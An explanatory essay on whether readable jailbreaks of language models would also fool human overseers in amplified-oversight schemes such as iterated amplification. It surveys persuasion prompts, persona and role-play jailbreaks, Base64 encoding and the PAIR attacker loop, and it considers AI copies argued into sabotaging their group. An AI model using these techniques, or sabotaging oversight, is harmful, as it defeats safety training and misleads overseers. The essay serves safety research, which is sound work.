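# Human-readable attacks on AI models and whether they also fool human overseers

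## Why amplified oversight rests on a human judge

AI companies train language models, which are systems that read and write text, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Other people look for inputs that get past this training. Some successful inputs look like noise, with strings of characters no one would think to write. Others are ordinary prose, such as a persuasive plea, a piece of role-play, or a fluent argument for a false conclusion. People can read and follow this prose, so it might work on them too.

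Whether these attacks also fool people matters because people supervise AI. Developers commonly have human raters compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*), and the judging gets harder as the outputs grow longer and more technical. Amplified oversight is the attempt to use AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform human experts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that an older name for it, scalable oversight, can also mean checking a very large number of inputs. Amplified oversight schemes include AI critics that point out flaws, debates between two AIs in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, where the human's role is easiest to see.

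### Iterated amplification and HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that one person can neither do well nor judge well. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. Human snap judgements about this may be far from the best available, and anyone who wants to learn from results has to wait about ten years for each data point. But a person can break the question up, and then break up the pieces:

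- Which transit design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes or groups of riders does each design serve badly?
    - How much capacity does each have at the bottlenecks?
  - Which costs less in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
  - What could go wrong with each?

This is a small amplification tree. The person at the top, H, writes the three subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current AI, X, reads the answers and decides between the designs. H and the copies of X together form the composite Amplify^H(X), and training teaches X to predict the composite's answers. At first X answers at random, so the composite is no better than H alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. In the next round H has slightly useful help and gives slightly better answers, and X learns those. Each round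 needs only one level of the tree because repeating the rounds adds depth. The collaboration can also be inefficient, since X still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the answers. H′ then stands in for H and generates X's training data.

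Their experiments show that the loop can run. On five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. But a hand-coded program played H instead of a person, and the authors say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The results also don't show whether an overseer could be fooled, because a short program can't be persuaded of something false.

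Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. If M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M) and training works perfectly, in the limit M reaches a fixed point, M = Amp(M), where the model answers exactly as the human would with that same model to consult. Paul Christiano, who first described this ideal, calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the transit tree, every node would be the same person, and each copy would see only its own question and the answers from the copies it consulted. Reaching HCH would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time, so it serves as a theoretical target.

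The human, H, therefore has two roles in the scheme. H is the first overseer, whose decisions start the training, and every later node, whether H′ or X occupies it, imitates what H would do there. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that this setup has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the human combines the subanswers.

People usually present this reliance on a human as the scheme's attraction. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises the safety case as being that any capability or behaviour in the stronger AI originates from human supervision. But weaknesses can also originate from the human. Christiano himself has pointed out that if some text reliably makes H behave badly, a good imitation of H will behave badly on the same text. Hubinger likewise expects the safety of HCH to depend heavily on which humans are in the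 tree and what policy they follow.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts its protocol with oversight protocols that treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Its own protocol allows for a person carrying out a check wrongly, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Iterated amplification in its 2018 form looks closer to the protocols where human judgement sets the standard. Nothing in Amplify^H(X) marks one of H's answers as a mistake, so if an argument fools H, H's wrong answer goes into the training data as the right one.

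### Chance failures and attacks

According to Christiano, whether a group of copies could catch one that goes wrong depends on why it went wrong. He imagines many copies of himself working together, where on one day in a million a copy has a sudden urge to wreck everything. He thinks it is probably possible to combine agents that fail by chance into a group that fails less often, which he calls reliability amplification.

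A tree needs it, because delegation multiplies the opportunities for error. If an answer depends on ten copies and each fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. Redundancy pushes the other way. When three copies each fail independently with probability p, a majority vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which for p = 1% comes to about 0.03%. Real questions are messier than this, since two sound agents may give different good answers and split the vote. Christiano's version has three agents confer, propose an action each, and then mark which of the proposals they approve of. It helps as long as sound agents recognise a sound proposal better than chance.

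Suppose a clever argument convinces a copy of Christiano that he ought to sabotage the collaboration. If ten copies read the argument, all ten will become saboteurs. Voting doesn't prevent this, because the copies have the same weakness and are reading the same text. It even makes failure slightly more likely, since with p = 95% the formula above gives a group of three a 99.3% chance of failing. A panel of different people would presumably share fewer weaknesses than a panel of copies, but how many fewer has to be measured, and an argument that persuades one careful reader may well persuade the next.

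Christiano calls an input like this an attack. Security amplification is his name for the problem of combining agents that some inputs reliably defeat into a group that is harder to defeat than any member. His candidate method, meta-execution, spreads a question over many agents so that each sees only a small piece. He measures a system's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, and he wants each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also raises the worry that some weirdly compelling argument might cause a group of aligned agents to "go insane". It lists whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

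Security amplification also requires a first overseer that rarely fails on random inputs, because otherwise there would be no security to amplify. Christiano holds that humans are secure enough to start with, and he judges this by whether other humans can reliably exploit them.

By that standard, the premise is plausible. Fraudsters and demagogues succeed with some people some of the time, but nobody seems to have a text that reliably turns a careful, well-briefed person against their own colleagues. However, that standard assumes a human attacker, and what reaches a node in the tree was written by whoever posed the question and, increasingly, by AI. Christiano wants security amplification partly because he expects a system that optimises hard for human approval to find the inputs on which human judgement goes wrong. The premise is therefore only that humans are hard enough to fool at the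 start, while the AI is weak. After that, amplification has to raise the difficulty faster than the AI's skill at persuasion grows.

Another defence in the FAQ is that the more rational people are, the fewer conclusions they can reach through reasoning they approve of, and that some people may already be rational enough that long reflection would lead them only to correct beliefs. This claim applies only to reflection without adversarial pressure, so it does not help much against someone who chooses arguments in order to mislead.

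### Semantic attacks and three ways to be fooled

Testing the premise directly means running attacks on people, which is slow and ethically awkward. Attacking language models is easier, but whether the results are evidence about people depends on the kind of attack and the kind of failure.

A token-level attack is an input whose exact characters or tokens (the word fragments in which a language model takes in text) trigger the failure, and it often looks like gibberish to a reader. A semantic attack reads as normal language and works through its meaning. Semantic attacks are the relevant ones for human overseers because a person might react to an argument as a model does, while there is little reason to think a person would share a model's reaction to a peculiar string. A readable attack isn't necessarily semantic, since a fluent paragraph could still work because of one phrase that a model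 happens to handle oddly. An attack is more likely to be semantic if it keeps working after someone has thoroughly reworded it.

"Fooled" is the vaguer word, and it covers at least three failures:

- A compliance failure: doing something one should have refused to do.
- A judgement failure: accepting a bad answer as a good one.
- A cooperation failure: ceasing to work honestly with the rest of the group.

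All three could happen in the transit tree. In a compliance failure, someone asks which station would be easiest to attack, presents the question as safety planning, and gets an answer from a node. In a judgement failure, the overseer believes a fluent subanswer that puts construction at half its real cost. In the third case, a subanswer contains an argument that the whole planning exercise is corrupt and that a decent person would quietly skew the result, and the overseer starts doing so. Christiano means this third case when he talks about attacks.

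A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse, so jailbreak studies measure compliance failures. The human's role in the tree depends mostly on the absence of two other kinds of failure, those of judgement and cooperation. Christiano counts an agent as cooperative when it is honest with the person it is talking to, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. A jailbroken model that gives accurate instructions for something dangerous meets that standard fairly well. It has failed to refuse, but refusal is a separate policy that its developers trained into it.

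Still, the categories overlap. If a false backstory causes a model to misclassify a harmful request as legitimate before complying, a person might make the same mistake. A high jailbreak success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether human overseers would be fooled, and its strength depends on why the jailbreak worked.

### What transfer from models to people would mean

The remaining question is whether a text that fools a model is more likely than other texts to fool a person. An attack transfers when it works on another system more often than chance would give. For people, this means fixing a pool of texts and a kind of failure and then comparing two probabilities. There is transfer if

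P(human fooled | model fooled) > P(human fooled).

Attacks transfer to people if a larger share of people fall for the texts that fooled the model than for texts from the whole pool. A study that reports only the first share hasn't shown transfer, since people might have fallen for the other texts just as often.

Shi and colleagues provide data in nearly this form, with ordinary errors in place of attacks. They collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions from safety-relevant tasks, such as recognising deceptive or unsafe behaviour by an AI, and took the plurality answer of three paid raters as the human verdict. That verdict was wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and on 63.3% of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. If its errors were independent of the human ones, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were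 wrong on 22%. The paper calls this difference the excess joint error.

Humans and models evidently get similar questions wrong. That doesn't show that they err for similar reasons, because some questions are hard for everyone. A study of attacks would need to hold the underlying question fixed and vary the misleading text. In the same paper, errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini but only at 0.41 between humans and models, which is a reason for caution about using models as stand-ins for people. An attack that transfers easily between models may transfer less easily to a human reader.

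Even a clear finding of transfer would not show how large the danger is, because that also depends on how many readers the arguments fool. Suppose that misleading arguments of some kind fool 2% of readers, and that the ones which also fool a model fool 6%. Fooling the model then goes with a threefold increase in the share of readers fooled, but 94% of readers still resist. If the arguments instead fooled half of all readers whether or not they worked on a model, there would be no transfer, yet the premise about human security would be in serious doubt.

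An overseer in an amplification tree reads answers from copies of the AI, whereas the unassisted raters judged alone. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help that resemble this. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with short rationales. In the other, Gemini split the task into subtasks and usually filled in the answers for the rater to review. On the questions the assisting model got wrong when it worked alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Accuracy rose on the questions the model got right. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so the help may not explain the whole drop. No one was trying to mislead these raters. The form of help seems to matter. In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant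 that displayed its verdict and confidence, and showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

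## Persuasion and role-play as ways to jailbreak a model

Researchers have found that persuasion can get language models to answer requests they otherwise refuse. The user might give a reason, mention a credential, pay a compliment or ask for something smaller first, as people do when they want a favour from a reluctant stranger. Other readable jailbreaks change the setting, for example by telling the model to play a character or by presenting the request as part of a story. Both kinds work on models, but how much we can learn from them about human overseers depends on whether a person in the model's place would have had the same reason to comply.

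### Persuasive adversarial prompts

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, ran a large study of persuasion on the models of 2023. They first collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing, and sorted them into 15 strategies. Some techniques are ordinary good argument, such as logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion. Others include compliments, time pressure, endorsement by an authority, and foot-in-the-door, where a small request prepares the way for a larger one. The list also includes threats, false promises and misrepresentation, which the researchers class as unethical. They define each technique and give an example of someone using it to persuade a smoker to quit.

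A persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP) is a refused request rewritten with one of these techniques. It asks for the same thing with a different justification. For example, instead of bluntly demanding instructions for something harmful, a user might condemn the harm it does and ask how it works in order to help prevent it.

The researchers wanted thousands of persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs), but GPT-4's safety training made it unreliable at writing them. When they gave it a question about self-harm to rewrite, it asked for healthier ways of coping instead. So they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on 120 examples, three for each technique. Each example contained a plain request, the name of a technique and the finished PAP. The resulting attacker model could rewrite a new request using whichever technique they named. Three annotators examined 240 of its prompts and judged that 93%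 used the assigned technique correctly. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) describes an easier way to produce such prompts, using a model without safety training to do the rewriting.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. In earlier work, GPT-4's ratings had agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A rating of 5 doesn't establish that anyone could do damage with the answer. They leave that question open and point out that people can find some of the same information with a search engine.

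The first experiment tested GPT-3.5 with 33,600 persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) based on 42 harmful requests, all of which the model refused when they were made plainly. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request, while threats did poorly. The best technique varied with the subject. Logical appeal was very effective at getting unauthorised legal advice but much less so at getting political campaign material, where negative emotional appeals did better.

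The main success rates come from a second experiment with 50 harmful requests. The team trained a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had already worked and tested it on five models. For each request, the team tried one technique after another, each in a fresh conversation, until the judge reported a success. Within ten trials, the attack worked on 92% of the requests for both GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and on 94% for GPT-3.5.

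A "trial" in this study is a pass through all 40 techniques, so ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88%. These rates are a poor guide to how persuasive any one message was. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of the 400 would work about 98% of the time. The headline figure alone is therefore consistent with persuasion that nearly always fails, although the first experiment shows that some techniques did far better than 1% on GPT-3.5.

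The models also had no record of earlier attempts. A human expert who received the same request hundreds of times, with a new justification each time, would soon realize they were being manipulated. The copies in an amplification tree would have no record either if each sees only its own question, so an attacker who can ask repeatedly might do better against the tree than against a single person who remembers the earlier requests.

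Zeng and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be easier to persuade, since persuasion worked on GPT-4 in fewer trials than on GPT-3.5. The evidence for this is weak. After three trials, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request out of 50 than on GPT-3.5, and after ten trials it had worked on GPT-3.5 for one more. The difference between companies is much clearer, as three trials never worked on either of the two Claude models from Anthropic. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain this, but they could not test it. Claude 2 was still vulnerable to hand-written templates that set up an imaginary scenario, which got harmful answers in 376 of 3,850 attempts, about 10%.

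It is also unclear how much the named techniques contributed to the persuasion. The paper's example prompts for logical appeal, authority endorsement, emotional appeal and misrepresentation all claim an academic or protective purpose as well. Perhaps that claim had most of the effect and the technique had little. The study compares PAPs only with the plain requests, so it can't separate the two effects. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same taxonomy to build an attacker model, lists logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion as the most effective techniques. All four supply reasons or supposed facts, and none relies mainly on pressure.

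### Defences, and what they suggest about the attack

Filters that look for improbable text don't help against PAPs, which read normally, and the researchers did not test these filters. They tested defences that randomly drop, insert or swap parts of the prompt and check whether the answer changes. These lowered the ten-trial success rate on GPT-4 only from 92% to between 80% and 86%. Having another model reword the prompt lowered the rate to 60% on GPT-4 and 34% on Llama-2. PAPs therefore seem to work mostly through their meaning rather than their exact wording on GPT-4, and less clearly so on Llama-2, although rewording might also remove some of the persuasion.

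Defences aimed at persuasion did better. In one, the researchers added a standing instruction that told the model, among other things, that it was not easily persuaded. The attack success rate fell to 38% on GPT-4 and 12% on GPT-3.5, with almost no loss on a test of general helpfulness. In another, a fine-tuned summariser reduced each prompt to its core request before the target model saw it. This cut the success rate to 2% on GPT-4, so the model could recognise a request it should refuse once the persuasive argument was removed. However, GPT-4's helpfulness score fell from 8.97 to 6.65. Summarising also removes legitimate context, such as a toxicologist's professional reason for asking a question.

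The persuasion defences also stopped a token-level attack called GCG, which appends gibberish to a request. On GPT-3.5, the standing instruction cut its success rate from 86% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues speculate that the gibberish may itself persuade models, even though people can't understand it. It seems at least as likely that the attack depends on exact tokens and so may break when the text around it changes. If so, the result gives no reason to expect such strings to have anything in common with arguments that persuade people.

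Zeng and colleagues also describe PAPs as "less effective now" in an update dated 9 October 2024, which appears in a copy of the project's README. They wrote it several months after disclosing the attack to the developers. They give no new success rates, so the 92% figure applies only to the models of 2023.

### Requests with and without a principle of influence

A success rate alone can't show that persuasion was responsible, because a longer, friendlier request might have worked just as well without it. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) therefore paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. It tested seven principles of influence made famous by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

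One study tested whether seven principles of persuasion could get GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to comply with objectionable requests. The researchers asked it to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic, and they compared a control prompt with a persuasive one for each principle. For authority, the user claimed to have been assured that the model would help, either by someone who knew nothing about AI (the control) or by a world-famous AI developer. For commitment, the persuasive version first got the model to do something minor and harmless. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, principle and version, 28,000 in all, and used another model to judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied. On average, it complied in 33% of conversations with the control prompts and 72% with the persuasive ones.

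The same group treats that study as preliminary and has since run a larger one on newer models. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so that each model worked through the problem in text before answering. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked how to synthesize six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of these increases were statistically significant.

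The table gives compliance without and then with each principle.

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini | Six substances, three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
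| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

The seven controls in the lidocaine column all ask for the same synthesis and leave the principle out or tone it down, yet compliance runs from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental differences in wording and set-up changed GPT-4o mini's compliance more than most of the principles did. It is hard to imagine a chemist's willingness to help varying that much between requests that make no serious attempt to persuade. The experiment shows that adding a principle usually raises compliance, but not that the model was weighing these cues as a person would. The authors also warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the principles. When they added more insults and drugs, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of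 the others changed from one analysis to the next.

The effect has shrunk from about 39 percentage points to 16. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the newer models being larger and able to reason, and to the insult in the first study being an easier request. The second reason can't account for much, because the effect in the first study was nearly the same for the drug (38 points) as for the insult (39). Better resistance in the newer models is a more plausible cause. Their reasoning sometimes described the user as trying to flatter them. Commitment accounts for a large part of the remaining effect, adding 36 points compared with an average of about 12 for the other six principles.

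From a larger pool, the researchers picked substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the 16 points apply to borderline requests. Persuasion might do much less for requests that models firmly refuse. The three models were also the smaller and cheaper ones in their families, so the study is only weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

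The newer prompts have also become somewhat less like anything a persuader would try on a person. In the published examples for authority and unity, both versions cast the model as a chemistry student whom someone approaches with the question. In the authority example, that person is a stranger in one version and Marie Curie, who died in 1934, in the other. The scarcity example is written as a message to software that is about to restart. Because these are partly role-play prompts, it is harder to say how much of the compliance is a response to social influence.

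### Personas, fictions and claimed contexts

A good answer depends on the situation, and a user can describe a situation that isn't the real one. The user can tell the model to answer as some character (a persona), make the request part of a story, game or simulation (a fiction), or assert something about the real world, such as being a nurse or needing the answer for a safety course (a claimed context). For the comparison with people, it matters that personas and fictions are usually presented as pretence, whereas a claimed context is meant to be believed.

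In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested personas at scale. The attacker chooses a category of misuse, writes a question in that category, thinks of a character who would happily answer it, and writes a prompt that gets the target model to take on that character. Given one suitable starting prompt, GPT-4 could do the last three steps. The team collected 45 answers from each target model in each of 43 categories.

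Giving the model a persona raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5% for GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61.0% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.9% for Vicuna-33B, an open model. These rates count every answer rather than the best of several tries, so they aren't comparable with the ten-trial figures for PAPs. The classifier that scored the answers missed about a third of the harmful ones in a hand-labelled sample, which suggests that the true rates were higher.

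But many of the questions were mild, because GPT-4 wrote them and tended to avoid anything explicit. For the category of advocating genocide, it wrote a question about population control methods, and another question in the test asked about the roles of men and women in society. A model playing a bigot will give a bigoted answer to that, and the classifier will correctly mark it as harmful. Across the three models, the rate of harmful answers was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 83% for disinformation campaigns, compared with 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. There are exceptions, such as insider trading at 71%, but a good part of the overall rate seems to measure how readily models voice nasty opinions in character rather than how readily they give out dangerous knowledge. The researchers did get detailed instructions for making drugs and bombs when a person adjusted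 the prompts and continued the conversation.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) compared 30 attack methods in *Jailbroken*, using requests that the developers had treated as harmful. Four of the methods were popular role-play templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks. They tried each template once on each of 32 requests and labelled the answers by hand. The best template worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5. Two others worked on about half of the requests with GPT-4, and the fourth worked on none.

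These templates almost never worked on Claude v1.3. The paper's text says that none of them succeeded, although its results table shows one succeeding on 9% of the requests. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have been crude, since Claude also refused a harmless request inside one of these templates, apparently because it had learned to reject the template itself. At least one of the study's other attacks still worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests.

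Oddly, Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted every PAP in three trials but did worse than GPT-4 and Vicuna against persona attacks. The studies used different questions and judges, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a model's resistance to persuasion seems to be a poor guide to its resistance to role-play, and vice versa. It would be rash to expect either to predict how people behave.

### Why safety training gives way

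Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later papers still start from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. One of the paper's test attacks asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely comes straight after an enthusiastic agreement, so the easiest way for the model to continue is to answer the question.

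The researchers checked this by changing the opening. The attack worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 with the enthusiastic opening and 6% with a neutral greeting. Another attack, which forbids the words and phrases that refusals usually contain, worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training objective itself. Safety training of the kind used for GPT-4's predecessors penalises a model for straying too far from its original text-predicting behaviour, so some trade-off between safety and that behaviour is built in.

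The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. The main example is a request written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64 and sometimes answered, whereas GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't understand the request. Few people can read Base64 unaided, so this attack isn't evidence of whether they would be fooled.

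Role-play templates exploit competing objectives in a fairly mechanical way. According to Wei and colleagues, the well-known DAN template combines dense instructions about how to play a character with a demand that answers begin with that character's name. Because the story is only one part of the template, the template's success rate can't show how much the story contributed. Claimed contexts, such as an educational or research purpose, may work similarly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies phrases about such purposes as using competing objectives, on the grounds that they strengthen the pull towards being helpful.

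Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their two explanations only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood and treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis.

Researchers who study persuasion tend to offer a different explanation, that models pick up human habits from human text. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) says models acquire patterns of social influence from the dialogue in their training data. Meincke and colleagues think it likely that models have seen countless passages where people defer to experts and return favours, and that human raters then reinforced these habits by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. They add that they don't know exactly why persuasion works. If this account is right,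 techniques that sway people should also sway models, at least roughly. Techniques that sway models wouldn't necessarily sway people, since a model could also have many weaknesses that no person has.

A simpler possibility for claimed contexts is that the model responds reasonably to a lie. Zeng and colleagues note that police may need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it. If a developer wants its model to help the police and the model can't check who is asking, a criminal who claims to be a police officer will sometimes get help. More safety training could make the model stricter, but it would then turn away more real officers. People who answer questions from strangers face the same trade-off.

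### The human counterparts

Of these jailbreaks, a false claim of authority or purpose most closely resembles a trick used on people, which in fraud is called pretexting. The caller invents an identity and a reason for asking, and the victim hands over something they would have refused an honest caller. Meincke and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, in which nurses were more likely to follow an improper medical order when the person on the telephone claimed to be a physician. People have defences that the models in these studies lacked, such as ringing back on a known number or asking a colleague. An overseer in an amplification tree might lack them too, because the node that received a question about vulnerable stations, presented as safety planning, would have only the text to judge by.

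Commitment had the largest effect of any principle in both of Meincke's studies, but a person and a model could easily respond to it in the same way for different reasons. Salespeople use it in the foot-in-the-door technique, and the usual explanation is that people like to act consistently with what they have already done. For a language model, an earlier helpful answer is also text that makes another helpful answer the natural continuation, much as an enthusiastic opening does. Compliments, favours and shared identity have everyday counterparts too, but the versions in the newer study involve imaginary encounters and are far from how anyone would use these tactics.

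Logical appeal is the technique most like what an overseer faces, because overseers have to weigh arguments. In these studies, however, the arguments were always for answering a request. The results therefore don't show whether the same model, or a person, would accept an equally fluent argument for a false answer.

Jailbreaks openly framed as fiction are the weakest evidence that people can be fooled the same way. Someone who reads a story in which a character argues persuasively for sabotage knows it is a story and has little reason to sabotage anything. The framing works on models partly because their output is text. A correct recipe for a poison is just as usable when a fictional chemist recites it, so a model can produce something harmful without believing anything false about the real world. A human writer could make the same mistake by putting too much accurate detail into a thriller,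 which would be a compliance failure rather than a judgement failure. If the attacker hides that the story is fiction, it becomes a pretext, and the comparison with fraud applies again.

None of these four research groups tested its requests on people. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work, and wonder whether humans would also give out harmful information in response to PAPs. Meincke and colleagues compare their models with the existing literature on influence, not with people given the same prompts. In the other two studies, people wrote prompts and labelled answers. So we don't know how many people these texts would persuade, or whether the texts that work on models tend to work on people too, and the comparison rests on analogy. The one quantitative hint is that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments, which is a reason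 to doubt that people would respond nearly as strongly to the same prompts.

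## Attacker models that search for the wording

Zeng and colleagues tested persuasive adversarial prompts by trying one technique after another, without adapting to the target model's refusals. A human con artist would respond to a refusal by changing the story. Other researchers have automated this step with an attacker model that reads each answer and then rewrites its prompt.

### The PAIR loop

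Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which later researchers have extended or used as a baseline. It needs no access to the target's internals, only the ability to send it prompts and read the answers. For each harmful request, it runs as follows:

```
run N = 30 streams in parallel; in each stream:
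    history = empty
    repeat up to K = 3 times:
        prompt = attacker(request, history)
        answer = target(prompt)
        score  = judge(prompt, answer)
        if score is "jailbroken": return prompt
        add prompt, answer and score to history
```

The attacker's system prompt comes in three versions, built around role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. Each version includes examples and an instruction to write an assessment of the last attempt before trying again. The attacker has the full history of its own stream, but the target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation, as in Zeng's tests.

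PAIR sends the target at most N × K prompts per request, or 90. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most successes came on the first or second prompt of a stream, and in streams of more than 50 prompts the attacker tended to loop. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from trying many openings than from learning from refusals. When the researchers removed the written assessments, the success rate against Vicuna fell only from 93% to 87%. Role-play was the most effective of the three approaches and on its own found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks in a test on Vicuna. This reliance on role-play makes PAIR's results weaker evidence about whether the attacks would fool people.

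The main test used 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. The targets date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date. The last two columns show what share of the prompts that succeeded against GPT-4 or Vicuna also worked on the model in that row.

| Target | Success within 90 queries | Mean queries per success | GPT-4 prompts that also worked | Vicuna prompts that also worked |
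|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 71% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 27% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2% | 1% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

A successful search against Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

### Why the prompts stay readable

GCG, the token-level attack that appends gibberish to a request, also searches for a working input, but it edits the text directly. It uses the target's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the output, to pick replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, it tried 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or about 256,000 queries per request. Nothing in this procedure favours readable strings, and only a minute fraction of the roughly 10⁹⁰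 possible 20-token strings from a 32,000-token vocabulary are English.

PAIR can only choose among texts that its attacker model writes, and a language model writes fluent text almost all the time. Suppose the attacker produces gibberish with probability q on each try, and the search returns one of n tries by any rule at all. The chance that it returns gibberish is then at most

n × q,

because the gibberish has to turn up among the n tries before the search can select it. If q is one in a million, 90 tries give at most a 90-in-a-million chance, however well gibberish would have scored. Revision changes what the attacker writes from one try to the next, but the bound still holds if q is the highest probability at any step. It gives less assurance when someone trains the attacker on the score, since that training could raise q itself.

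Results from filters that reject improbable text mostly support this. One such filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. PAIR's rate fell from 48% to 40% on GPT-4 but from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5, so a fair number of its prompts must be improbable enough for the filter to reject, even though a person can read them.

### Transfer between models

Prompts that PAIR found against Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, while GCG's strings worked 4% of the time on each. Chao and colleagues think this is because PAIR's prompts work through their meaning and so exploit weaknesses shared by models trained on similar data. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap and suggest another possible reason, that developers had updated their models to resist GCG. Chao and colleagues found no such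 gap on GPT-3.5, where GCG's strings worked 57% of the time and PAIR's prompts 52%.

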